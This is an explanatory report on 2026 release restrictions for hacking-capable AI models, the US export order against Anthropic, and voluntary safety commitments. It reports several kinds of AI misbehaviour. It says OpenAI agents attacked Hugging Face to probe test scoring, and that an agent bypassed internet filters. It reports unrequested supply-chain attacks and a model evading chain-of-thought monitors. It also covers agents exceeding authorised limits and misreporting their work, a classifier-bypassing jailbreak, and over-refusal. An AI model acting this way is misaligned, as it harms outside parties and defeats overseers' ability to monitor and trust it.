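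The split still has weaknesses. Someone could reach the stronger model by getting past the classifiers, or get Mythos 5 by stealing the weights. After its staff and outsiders tested the cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic concluded that breaking them was extremely difficult but not impossible. The US government suspended access to both versions later that month.

On 6 October Anthropic opened applications for the expanded Cyber Verification Program and moved Glasswing's existing members into the program's Specialized Access tier. All three tiers include Claude Mythos 5.1. In six months, Anthropic had widened access to its best hacking models from about 50 invited organisations to any security team that could qualify, although teams in the lower tiers still face the blocks described earlier.

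### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Nobody had asked them to attack an outside company. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI realised four days later that its agents had probably caused it. METR, which investigated alongside OpenAI, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

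OpenAI had turned off its product safeguards for testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Later tests led it to believe that those safeguards would have prevented the attack. This may be true, but it offers limited reassurance, because tests of a model's full ability have to run without those safeguards.

OpenAI acknowledged that it had also not monitored every test and training run in which models used tools. It had concentrated on the internal use of frontier models and on its largest reinforcement learning runs, which it considered most dangerous.

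#### What OpenAI paused

The incident led to several pauses, which press reports often merge into one. They covered different work and ended at different times:

| Start | What OpenAI stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the incident | Frontier models in its research clusters, where they could run code or use tools with internet access | Gradually, after staff had checked each type of work |
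| After the incident | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, including some training of Astra | After two weeks |
| After the incident | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | 28 August |
| 7 August | Any internal work with Astra that did not meet new security rules | As each piece of work met the rules |

OpenAI stopped only some development. It continued smaller training runs under stricter controls and moved safety research into the new, more secure environments first. On 18 August a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting, and on 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some small experimental runs. It said the cost and delay were great but gave no figures.

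The 7 August pause was a response to tests over the preceding days that showed a large improvement in Astra's hacking, not to the attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it announced this the next day. It added isolated test environments, encryption of the weights and monitoring whenever Astra acted as an agent.

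Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. By contrast, in Anthropic's account of its decision to limit the release of Mythos Preview, the company's policy played no part. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the Astra slowdown might be the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of hacking concerns. Anthropic had already limited Mythos Preview's release because of such concerns, but it had not announced a slowdown in the model's development.

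### GPT-6 Astra: Critical, and on sale two days later

On 1 September OpenAI definitively declared Astra Critical. It reported that the model scored perfectly on ExploitBench, the test of flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. In July, the best models had completed the final stage for about half of the flaws. Because Astra might have learned about those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws made public more recently. Astra was again far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at running its own code, and it used far fewer tokens. During the test it also found two zero-days and used them in an attack.

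Human experts then directed Astra at a hardened browser and operating system. It produced a browser attack that began when the browser opened a web file, escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an account with no special rights to full control. These results are much closer to a real attack than Anthropic's Firefox test in the spring, which had no sandbox to escape.

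OpenAI published evidence on two ways such a model could do severe harm: attackers could use it, or it could attack something on its own initiative.

Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would still not be enough to prevent misuse, because an attacker can keep trying. If every jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten different ones would have about a 59% chance of at least one success. This calculation does not estimate how often real attackers will succeed, because their attempts are not independent and OpenAI adds classifiers and account monitoring to the model's own refusals.

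To test for unauthorised attacks, OpenAI gave the models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests without safeguards, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how this test related to Astra's training, and added that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

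That caution was justified, because UK AISI reported later that month that Astra launched unrequested supply-chain attacks far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra had appeared much safer than Sol in OpenAI's test. Both results can be correct, since the tests covered different situations. But AISI's result makes it hard to accept OpenAI's zero as evidence that Astra will generally keep to its task.

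Another concern is that one of OpenAI's main safeguards, monitoring, had become less reliable by the time it released Astra, its most capable hacking model. The monitors work partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling this text and less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stressed that this happened mostly under instruction and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall.

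#### Which users got which abilities

OpenAI first said on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, and declared it Critical on 1 September. It released the model on 3 September, having judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. It restricted Astra's hacking features instead of withholding the model.

The version of Astra for ordinary customers blocks advanced hacking work. At first only a small group of "alpha testers" could use Astra's full abilities. OpenAI planned to widen access later through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work, but gave no date. Astra also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI's systems flag as risky.

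OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. When they do, ChatGPT users may have to review an action before Astra continues, and a task running through another company's software stops. Axios reported that Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher, told reporters the abilities would help defenders but could make attackers more effective without proper safeguards.

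OpenAI also had a business interest in releasing Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that the company regarded defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic. A restricted release let OpenAI serve some cybersecurity customers while it tested the safeguards. Its stated reason may still be true, but it would have had more to lose from withholding Astra altogether.

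### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI soon paused again. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had also said it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models with tools, and resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

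On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal safety tests (relayed by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). In those tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users had authorised, a problem that vetting customers would not have solved.

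The setback did not hold back the wider model line for long. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers in November, and UK AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by 1 December.

### Google, Meta, xAI and the open-weight developers

Other developers have explained much less. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access to it at first, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*. It is unclear how much the model's hacking ability contributed to that restriction. Google also has separate models for security work, including Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber.

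Mark Zuckerberg said in mid-September that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He mentioned the delay while arguing that the industry did not need a general slowdown, so it also served as an example of a company handling such concerns on its own. A month earlier, Meta had published the weights of a different model, Muse Glimmer. "Security" can refer to several things, so his statement does not establish that a hacking test prompted the delay.

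xAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, as 9to5Mac reported in *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6*. It does not appear to have announced a hacking threshold that the model reached, or a separate version for vetted defenders. That could mean that the model was less capable, that xAI restricted it quietly, or that it did neither test nor restrict it much. The public has no good way to tell.

The leading open-weight developers kept publishing their models. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 after the model had completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Mythos Preview was the first to finish. Kimi K3 was clearly weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview, so releasing its weights was less dangerous. But in April Anthropic had restricted a model with some of the same abilities to about 50 organisations, and within months anyone could download one. Xiaomi released its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro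 in September, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*.

The table lists the main decisions by release date, or by the date of the announcement if the developer held the model back.

| Model | Finding | Restriction | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI, February) | Passed the warning thresholds on three hacking tests | Open to paying customers with monitoring; identity checks for frequent high-risk work | OpenAI could not rule out the High level |
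| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April) | Found and exploited zero-days in major operating systems and browsers | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more, for cybersecurity only | Let defenders repair software while safeguards for wider release were not ready |
| GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber (OpenAI, spring) | Fewer refusals of security work than in the standard models | Verified defenders | Help defenders without giving the same help to attackers |
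| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, June) | Modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview | Trusted partners, beginning with Glasswing | Its abilities were too powerful for general use without safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, June) | The same model as Mythos 5 | Open to the public, but Opus 4.8 handles hacking requests | Prevent misuse while releasing the model's other abilities |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, summer) | Completed a simulated company attack in 1 of 10 runs | None possible after publication of the weights | – |
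| Grok 4.6 (xAI, August) | No hacking rating known | None known | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September) | Critical: built working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | Open to customers with hacking blocks; full abilities for a small group of testers | Keep attackers from using it while testing safeguards |
| A Muse model (Meta, September) | Unclear | Delayed | Safety and security concerns |
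| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, September) | Did not reliably stay within authorised limits | October release shelved | Results of internal safety tests |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google, September) | Unclear | Limited access at first | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI, November) | Critical | A small group of customers | Unclear |

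## What happened when the US government restricted a released model?

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department forbade it to give foreigners access to either model without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off worldwide. The restriction lasted 18 days. Violating the order could have led to criminal penalties, but the government had never published a rule on when it would restrict a model. No court decided whether the order was lawful.

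### The warning from Amazon

Researchers at Amazon found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past some of the safeguards separating it from Mythos 5. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House on Thursday 11 June. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reconstructs what followed, mostly from anonymous officials. The administration had asked Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, for feedback, according to a person familiar with Amazon's discussions. Officials checked the findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". On Friday about half a dozen officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, spoke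 with Dario Amodei in three calls and urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei argued that the bypass was specific and left most of the safeguards intact.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Amodei called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it, as Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported. Sacks added that the administration then acted reluctantly, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic called the dispute a misunderstanding and complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. Lutnick's letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m. that Friday, about a day after Jassy's warning.

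### What the letter required

The letter told Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before it exported either model or gave access to any "foreign person" anywhere. It threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). "Foreign person" covers anyone who is not a citizen or lawful resident of the United States, as well as organisations incorporated elsewhere, so it included some of Anthropic's staff.

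Americans could legally have kept using both models under the order. They lost access only because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A developer that knew every user's citizenship could have complied with the same order and kept serving its American customers, including any who had the jailbreak.

An export control is therefore an odd response to a jailbreak, which works equally well for American and foreign criminals. It suits another concern that Semafor reported, that China might gain access to Mythos or copy it through distillation. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), US officials also worried that Anthropic had given the model to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. The government may have had both concerns, but better classifiers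 would deal with the jailbreak, while Chinese access calls for stricter vetting of partners.

The shutdown also hurt defenders. The organisations using Mythos 5 to secure their software lost access to it, as did UK AISI, which was in the middle of testing the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

### How the restriction ended

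Anthropic sent technical staff to the Commerce Department on 15 June, and the two sides then talked daily. On 26 June Lutnick exempted trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The list of partners included more than 100 American institutions, some of them government agencies. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick could change the list "at any time" and left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. He lifted both restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

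OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 in the same weeks, so the government was limiting access to both companies' newest models at once:

| From | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | A small number of trusted partners | The public | Not released |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody | Not released |
| 26 June | More than 100 US institutions | Nobody | About 20 partners |
| 1 July | Approved US institutions, with wider access under discussion | The public | About 20 partners |
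| 9 July | No change announced | The public | The public |

Before the restriction ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also made four commitments to the government:

- Officials get early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards that go with them.
- Anthropic notifies officials of significant jailbreaks and lets them test the repairs.
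- It provides staff and computing power for joint research.
- It works with officials and other companies on a voluntary standard for security and testing.

These commitments come from Anthropic's own announcement, so it is unclear which of them Lutnick demanded. The promise of access to safeguards could be the most useful, because Executive Order 14409 does not provide for testing them. Lutnick publicly explained that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). That explanation gives other developers little idea how to get a restriction lifted.

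### Was the jailbreak serious?

Anthropic repeated the tasks in Amazon's report with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get from other models. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and the government does not seem to have published its own.

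Anthropic says it deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within this margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic considered Amazon's technique minor and noted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

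Officials still had some reason to worry. Outsiders had found a gap within two days of the public release, and nobody could be sure the next one would be as small. But acting on that worry alone would mean restricting every capable model, since probably no developer can make its safeguards completely resistant to jailbreaks. Anthropic warned that the same standard would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry. The warning is fair for models at Mythos 5's level but somewhat overstated for the whole industry, because a model that is poor at hacking can have weak safeguards without much danger.

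Regulators therefore need a way to tell serious jailbreaks from minor ones. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which would score a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks it works for
- how little effort an attacker needs to make use of it
- how easily someone could find the technique

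On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low for capability and breadth. It might score higher for ease, because it essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Lutnick had to decide whether to withdraw a model, and the proposal does not yet specify what total score would justify that.

The new classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. If Anthropic's tests are right, the repair made the model somewhat less convenient for ordinary customers but did little to hinder attackers.

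### The legal grounds

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*, the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It had never sent one this broad. The law firm analysis Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions that the letter relied on:

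- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

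Both depend on an export of something the department controls, and it was disputed whether Anthropic was exporting anything.

One dispute is over whether a model counts as controlled technology. The statute defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of a product, software or other technology. The design of a chipmaking machine clearly fits, since a factory needs it to build the machine. The letter did not identify anything that Fable or Mythos was necessary for. The Commerce Department might argue that a hacking model is necessary to develop certain exploits, but human experts can write exploits too. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered the weights of some models, but the letter was new in controlling the model itself.

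The other dispute is over remote access. When someone in Canada uses Fable 5, they send a request to a computer that holds the model and get an answer back, but the weights don't move. BIS published advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions for years, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act that would let BIS regulate such access. The bill suggests that BIS lacked that power, although legislators sometimes write a law just to remove doubt.

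The letter also went further than its stated purpose. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills gave some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. But Section 744.22 is about listed countries, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out, and the letter covered foreigners from every country. A risk of diversion to China does not obviously justify requiring a licence for a user in Canada.

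Three days after the order, Rozenshtein (2026) took a more favourable view in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calling the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. The remote-access objection looks hardest for the government to answer, because its own published opinions support the objection.

#### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington, DC, and asked the judge to cancel the order. The company relied on Anthropic's models and had Canadian developers working from Canada. It argued, among other things, that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

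Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion dropped the case after access returned. Spencer Fane represented Legion, and one of the firm's lawyers said the case was about whether an agency could shut off a commercial AI service "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The judge never ruled on that question.

Future orders could avoid court review in the same way. A developer that wants its model back quickly has good reason to negotiate instead of suing, and a customer's lawsuit may become pointless before a judge rules on it. Anthropic was not a party to Legion's case and, when asked about it, pointed to a statement thanking the administration for working with the company.

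### The limited start of GPT-5.6 Sol

The government limited OpenAI's release without a letter or a licence. According to Quartz (2026), the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to delay general access to GPT-5.6 Sol and two cheaper models so that the government could test their security. Only about 20 partners had access to the models from 26 June until the public release on 9 July.

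OpenAI objected to making such limits the "long-term default" (Fortune, 2026) but accepted this one as the best route to a wide release within weeks. A source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026) that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before the order against Anthropic, so fear of export controls was probably not its only reason for cooperating.

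The OpenAI delay and the Anthropic shutdown both lasted about two weeks, but the delay did less damage because no customer had yet built anything on GPT-5.6. Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from products and workflows that already depended on it. Fable 5 had also been available to attackers for three days before the order.

### Kessler's testimony and the missing rules

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, answered questions about the letter at a House budget hearing on 14 July. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments had not reviewed it and did not need to, because they review licence applications and an is-informed letter is a different procedure, according to S&P Global (2026).

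That may be correct for Section 744.22, but it leaves open a question about the letter's other legal ground. In June, two Democratic and two Republican House members had asked whether the department followed the interagency and public-notice process that Section 4817 requires for identifying an emerging technology (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

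Kessler also denied that the order was based on a phone call. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI handled such assessments for the department. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap. Without a published assessment, outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI found such a gap before Lutnick signed the letter or examined the safeguards mainly afterwards.

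Swift (2026) reports in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that Kessler, when asked what would make the next developer cooperate, said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal". Kessler also called the restriction a step towards objective standards and said of public rules for the whole industry, "I think that's going to happen".

Officials had in practice used a binding power to stop a release, whether or not a court would have upheld it. They acted within about a day of a warning, and that speed would be valuable if a jailbreak really did unlock Mythos 5's full abilities. But there was no published threshold for which abilities or jailbreaks would lead to a restriction, no published procedure giving Anthropic notice, a deadline for a decision or a right of appeal, and no standard for how much evidence the government needed. Testing before release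 had not protected Anthropic from the restriction either, even though the company says the US government helped it test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

On 3 August, five senators asked the administration to supply these missing rules in a letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026). They wanted to know how it would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from a fixable weakness or an unacceptable capability, and how a company could challenge a decision. They accepted that the security concerns might have been real, but warned that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the June order, but share prices rise for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that customers switched. Their other example is more concrete. When Hugging Face investigated a July break-in by OpenAI's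 agents, it used a Chinese model because American models refused too much of the work. Anthropic's new classifier could make that problem worse, because it blocks more harmless requests than the old one.

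## Do voluntary commitments change release decisions?

A company may hold back a dangerous model to keep a promise, or because it is short of computing power, worried about its reputation or under pressure from officials, and its announcement can read much the same in each case. Of the 2026 decisions to hold back hacking models, only the delay of GPT-6 Astra gives fairly good evidence that a published commitment made a difference. The commitment affected when and how OpenAI released the model, but OpenAI still released it. Studies of more companies mostly check whether the companies published what they had promised to, and quite often they had not.

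### What would count as evidence

A voluntary commitment probably changed a decision if four things are true:

1. The text required the action. The company had published the commitment beforehand, and the commitment called for what the company then did.
2. The action cost the company something, such as revenue, time or computing power.
3. The company cited the rule when it explained the decision.
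4. Other explanations are not enough. These include scarce computing capacity, reputation, legal liability and government pressure.

The hardest part of showing that a commitment changed a release decision is ruling out other explanations, because that depends on what the company would have done without the commitment. A company's reference to its own policy is the easiest evidence to fake, since it can quote the policy to justify something it wanted to do anyway. But if a company doesn't mention its policy at all, the policy probably didn't matter much.

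Since January 2026, California law has required the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it, so in any of the 2026 cases, a company that kept its commitments may have done so partly to avoid a penalty.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's policy has no hacking threshold, and the company noted that the policy did not require it to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public. The policy covers new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from these weapons would remain low even if everyone could use the model.

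It is unclear how much Anthropic gave up by restricting Mythos Preview. Gizmodo argues that limited computing capacity was probably at least as important to the decision as safety. If Anthropic could not have served millions of customers anyway, it lost little by serving about 50 organisations. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* sympathises with cynics who think that Anthropic frightens people to promote its models, and points out that the company released Fable, a version of Mythos with guardrails, only two months after calling Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public.

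Neither explanation fits the design of Fable 5 very well. Its classifiers send hacking requests to a weaker model but let customers use the stronger one for most other work. A company that only wanted to save computing power would have little reason to single out hacking. Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product executive, told Fortune (2026) that the company released Fable 5 when it did because it had become more confident in its guardrails. Her explanation is consistent with that design, although a shortage of computing power may still have contributed to the small number of partners in April.

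So Anthropic probably did restrict Mythos Preview at least partly out of concern about hacking, but no published commitment made it do so.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's rule for Critical models required safeguards during development as well as before release, and it was about 16 months old when the company applied it to Astra. On 1 September OpenAI cited the Critical threshold and reported that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks to strengthen its protections.

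The length of the resulting delay is uncertain. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after warning that the model might be Critical, but it had not announced a release date before the warning. It would have spent some of those days on ordinary preparation anyway.

The main rival explanation for OpenAI's two-week training pause is the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes the pause to the attack, not to the threshold. Sam Altman gave a general explanation, writing that OpenAI had "always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

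The attack explains the pause of 7 August less well, because it followed tests of Astra, which had not taken part in the attack. The framework attached consequences to the test results, and OpenAI acted on them within a day. But OpenAI might have done the same without a framework, especially since it had learned less than three weeks earlier that its agents had broken into another company.

Anthropic offers a rough comparison with OpenAI, which had a hacking threshold and slowed down. Anthropic had no such threshold and did not slow down, insisting in mid-August that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to, as Axios reported. Thresholds could explain the difference, but so could greater caution at the company with the most embarrassing recent incident, and two companies are too few to tell these explanations apart. The companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public,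 which made both delay and another scandal expensive.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

OpenAI does not appear to have cited any rule when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model did not quite meet the bar for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misbehaviour by a Critical model, so a model that often exceeded its authority could fall short of it. But the framework sets no measurable limit for this, and Jain's "bar" seems to be an unpublished internal standard.

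The decision probably hurt OpenAI. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, GPT-6.1 Astra had become less likely to give up on hard tasks, so OpenAI gave up a product that was better in some ways. Customers who had expected an upgrade in October waited until 17 November for GPT-6.2 Astra, but the harm was limited because they could still use GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI had other reasons to wait. On 20 September, an agent running on a different model had got around the company's internet restrictions, and OpenAI had then paused much of its work. A few weeks later, releasing another model that tended to exceed its limits would have looked reckless. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because few businesses want an agent that misreports its own work. A company with no safety framework might have held the model back for quality control.

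OpenAI's next releases make it harder to believe that it applies a fixed standard. Its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that both models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of incomplete reporting, yet it released these two models. That may have been reasonable, since the fault may have been milder and both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But OpenAI does not appear to have published comparable scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can't tell whether it held the later models to the same standard or a lower one.

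Pressure to release was strong by then. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

| Decision | Did a published text require it? | Was it costly? | Did the company cite the rule? | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
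| Keeping Mythos Preview from the public | No | Probably, but less so if computing was scarce | No, Anthropic said its policy did not require this | Computing capacity, reputation, the company's own judgement |
| Delaying Astra and adding safeguards | Yes | Yes, by an unknown amount | Yes | The Hugging Face attack, reputation, legal risk |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | No specific limit known | Yes | Apparently not | The September incident, public scrutiny, product quality |

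Government pressure explains these three decisions less convincingly than it explains OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6, which the government had requested. OpenAI's own framework deserves little credit for that delay.

The public evidence on all three does not cover the companies' internal decisions. To settle the Astra case, one would want the release date that OpenAI had planned in July, the recommendation of its Safety Advisory Group and some record of what managers would have done otherwise. The public also hears mainly about decisions that companies choose to announce, so the table would omit a developer that quietly dropped a model because of its framework or quietly ignored the framework.

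### What companies promised the White House

Researchers can study many more promises if they ask the simpler question of whether companies kept them. The most detailed attempt is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which examines eight commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden administration. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for hacking ability and other dangers before release, protecting unreleased weights, and reporting publicly on what models can do.

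The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company and had to support each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Initial disagreement was high for yes-or-no questions, and the researchers blame much of it on the vague wording of the commitments.

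| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 16 companies | 53.3% |
| Signed in July 2023 | 69.0% |
| Signed in September 2023 | 44.6% |
| Apple, signed in July 2024 | 13.3% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 74.4% |
| Other companies | 40.7% |

OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%. The companies that signed first had somewhat more time to publish documents, but every company in the first two groups had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score may only mean that a company promised to do what it was already doing.

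The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9%, but the individual companies' scores fit the lower figure.) For models that can hack, this is the most worrying result, because a thief who copies the weights avoids account checks and classifiers completely. The zeros mean that the public had no evidence that these 11 companies had kept their promise to protect weights, but they may still have done so. Some may have kept their security measures secret for good reasons, and some signatories do little model development of their own.

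Other scores make the companies look better than they should. The average for marking AI-made audio and images was 92.2%, partly because companies that made no such models got full marks. Every company got the point for reporting what its models can do, which the researchers attribute to market forces, since firms like to advertise their products' abilities. But only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested their models for every kind of danger listed in the commitments.

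This method measures disclosure, so it can understate or overstate how much a commitment changed a company's conduct. A company that kept a promise privately scores zero, while one that published something it would have published anyway scores one. Wang and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend that companies report whether a commitment changed what they did. None of their 30 indicators measures whether a company delayed or restricted a release.

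### What companies promised in Seoul

The promises from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 bear more directly on releases. Companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and to publish frameworks explaining how they would respond. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below a threshold. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI among the signatories.

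Sixteen companies signed at the summit and had until the next one, in Paris on 10–11 February 2025, to publish their frameworks, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025). The number of signatories later grew to 20. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported in November 2025 that eight of the 20, including all three Chinese signatories, had still not published a framework. This 40% failure rate is high, given that companies only had to write and publish a document to keep this promise.

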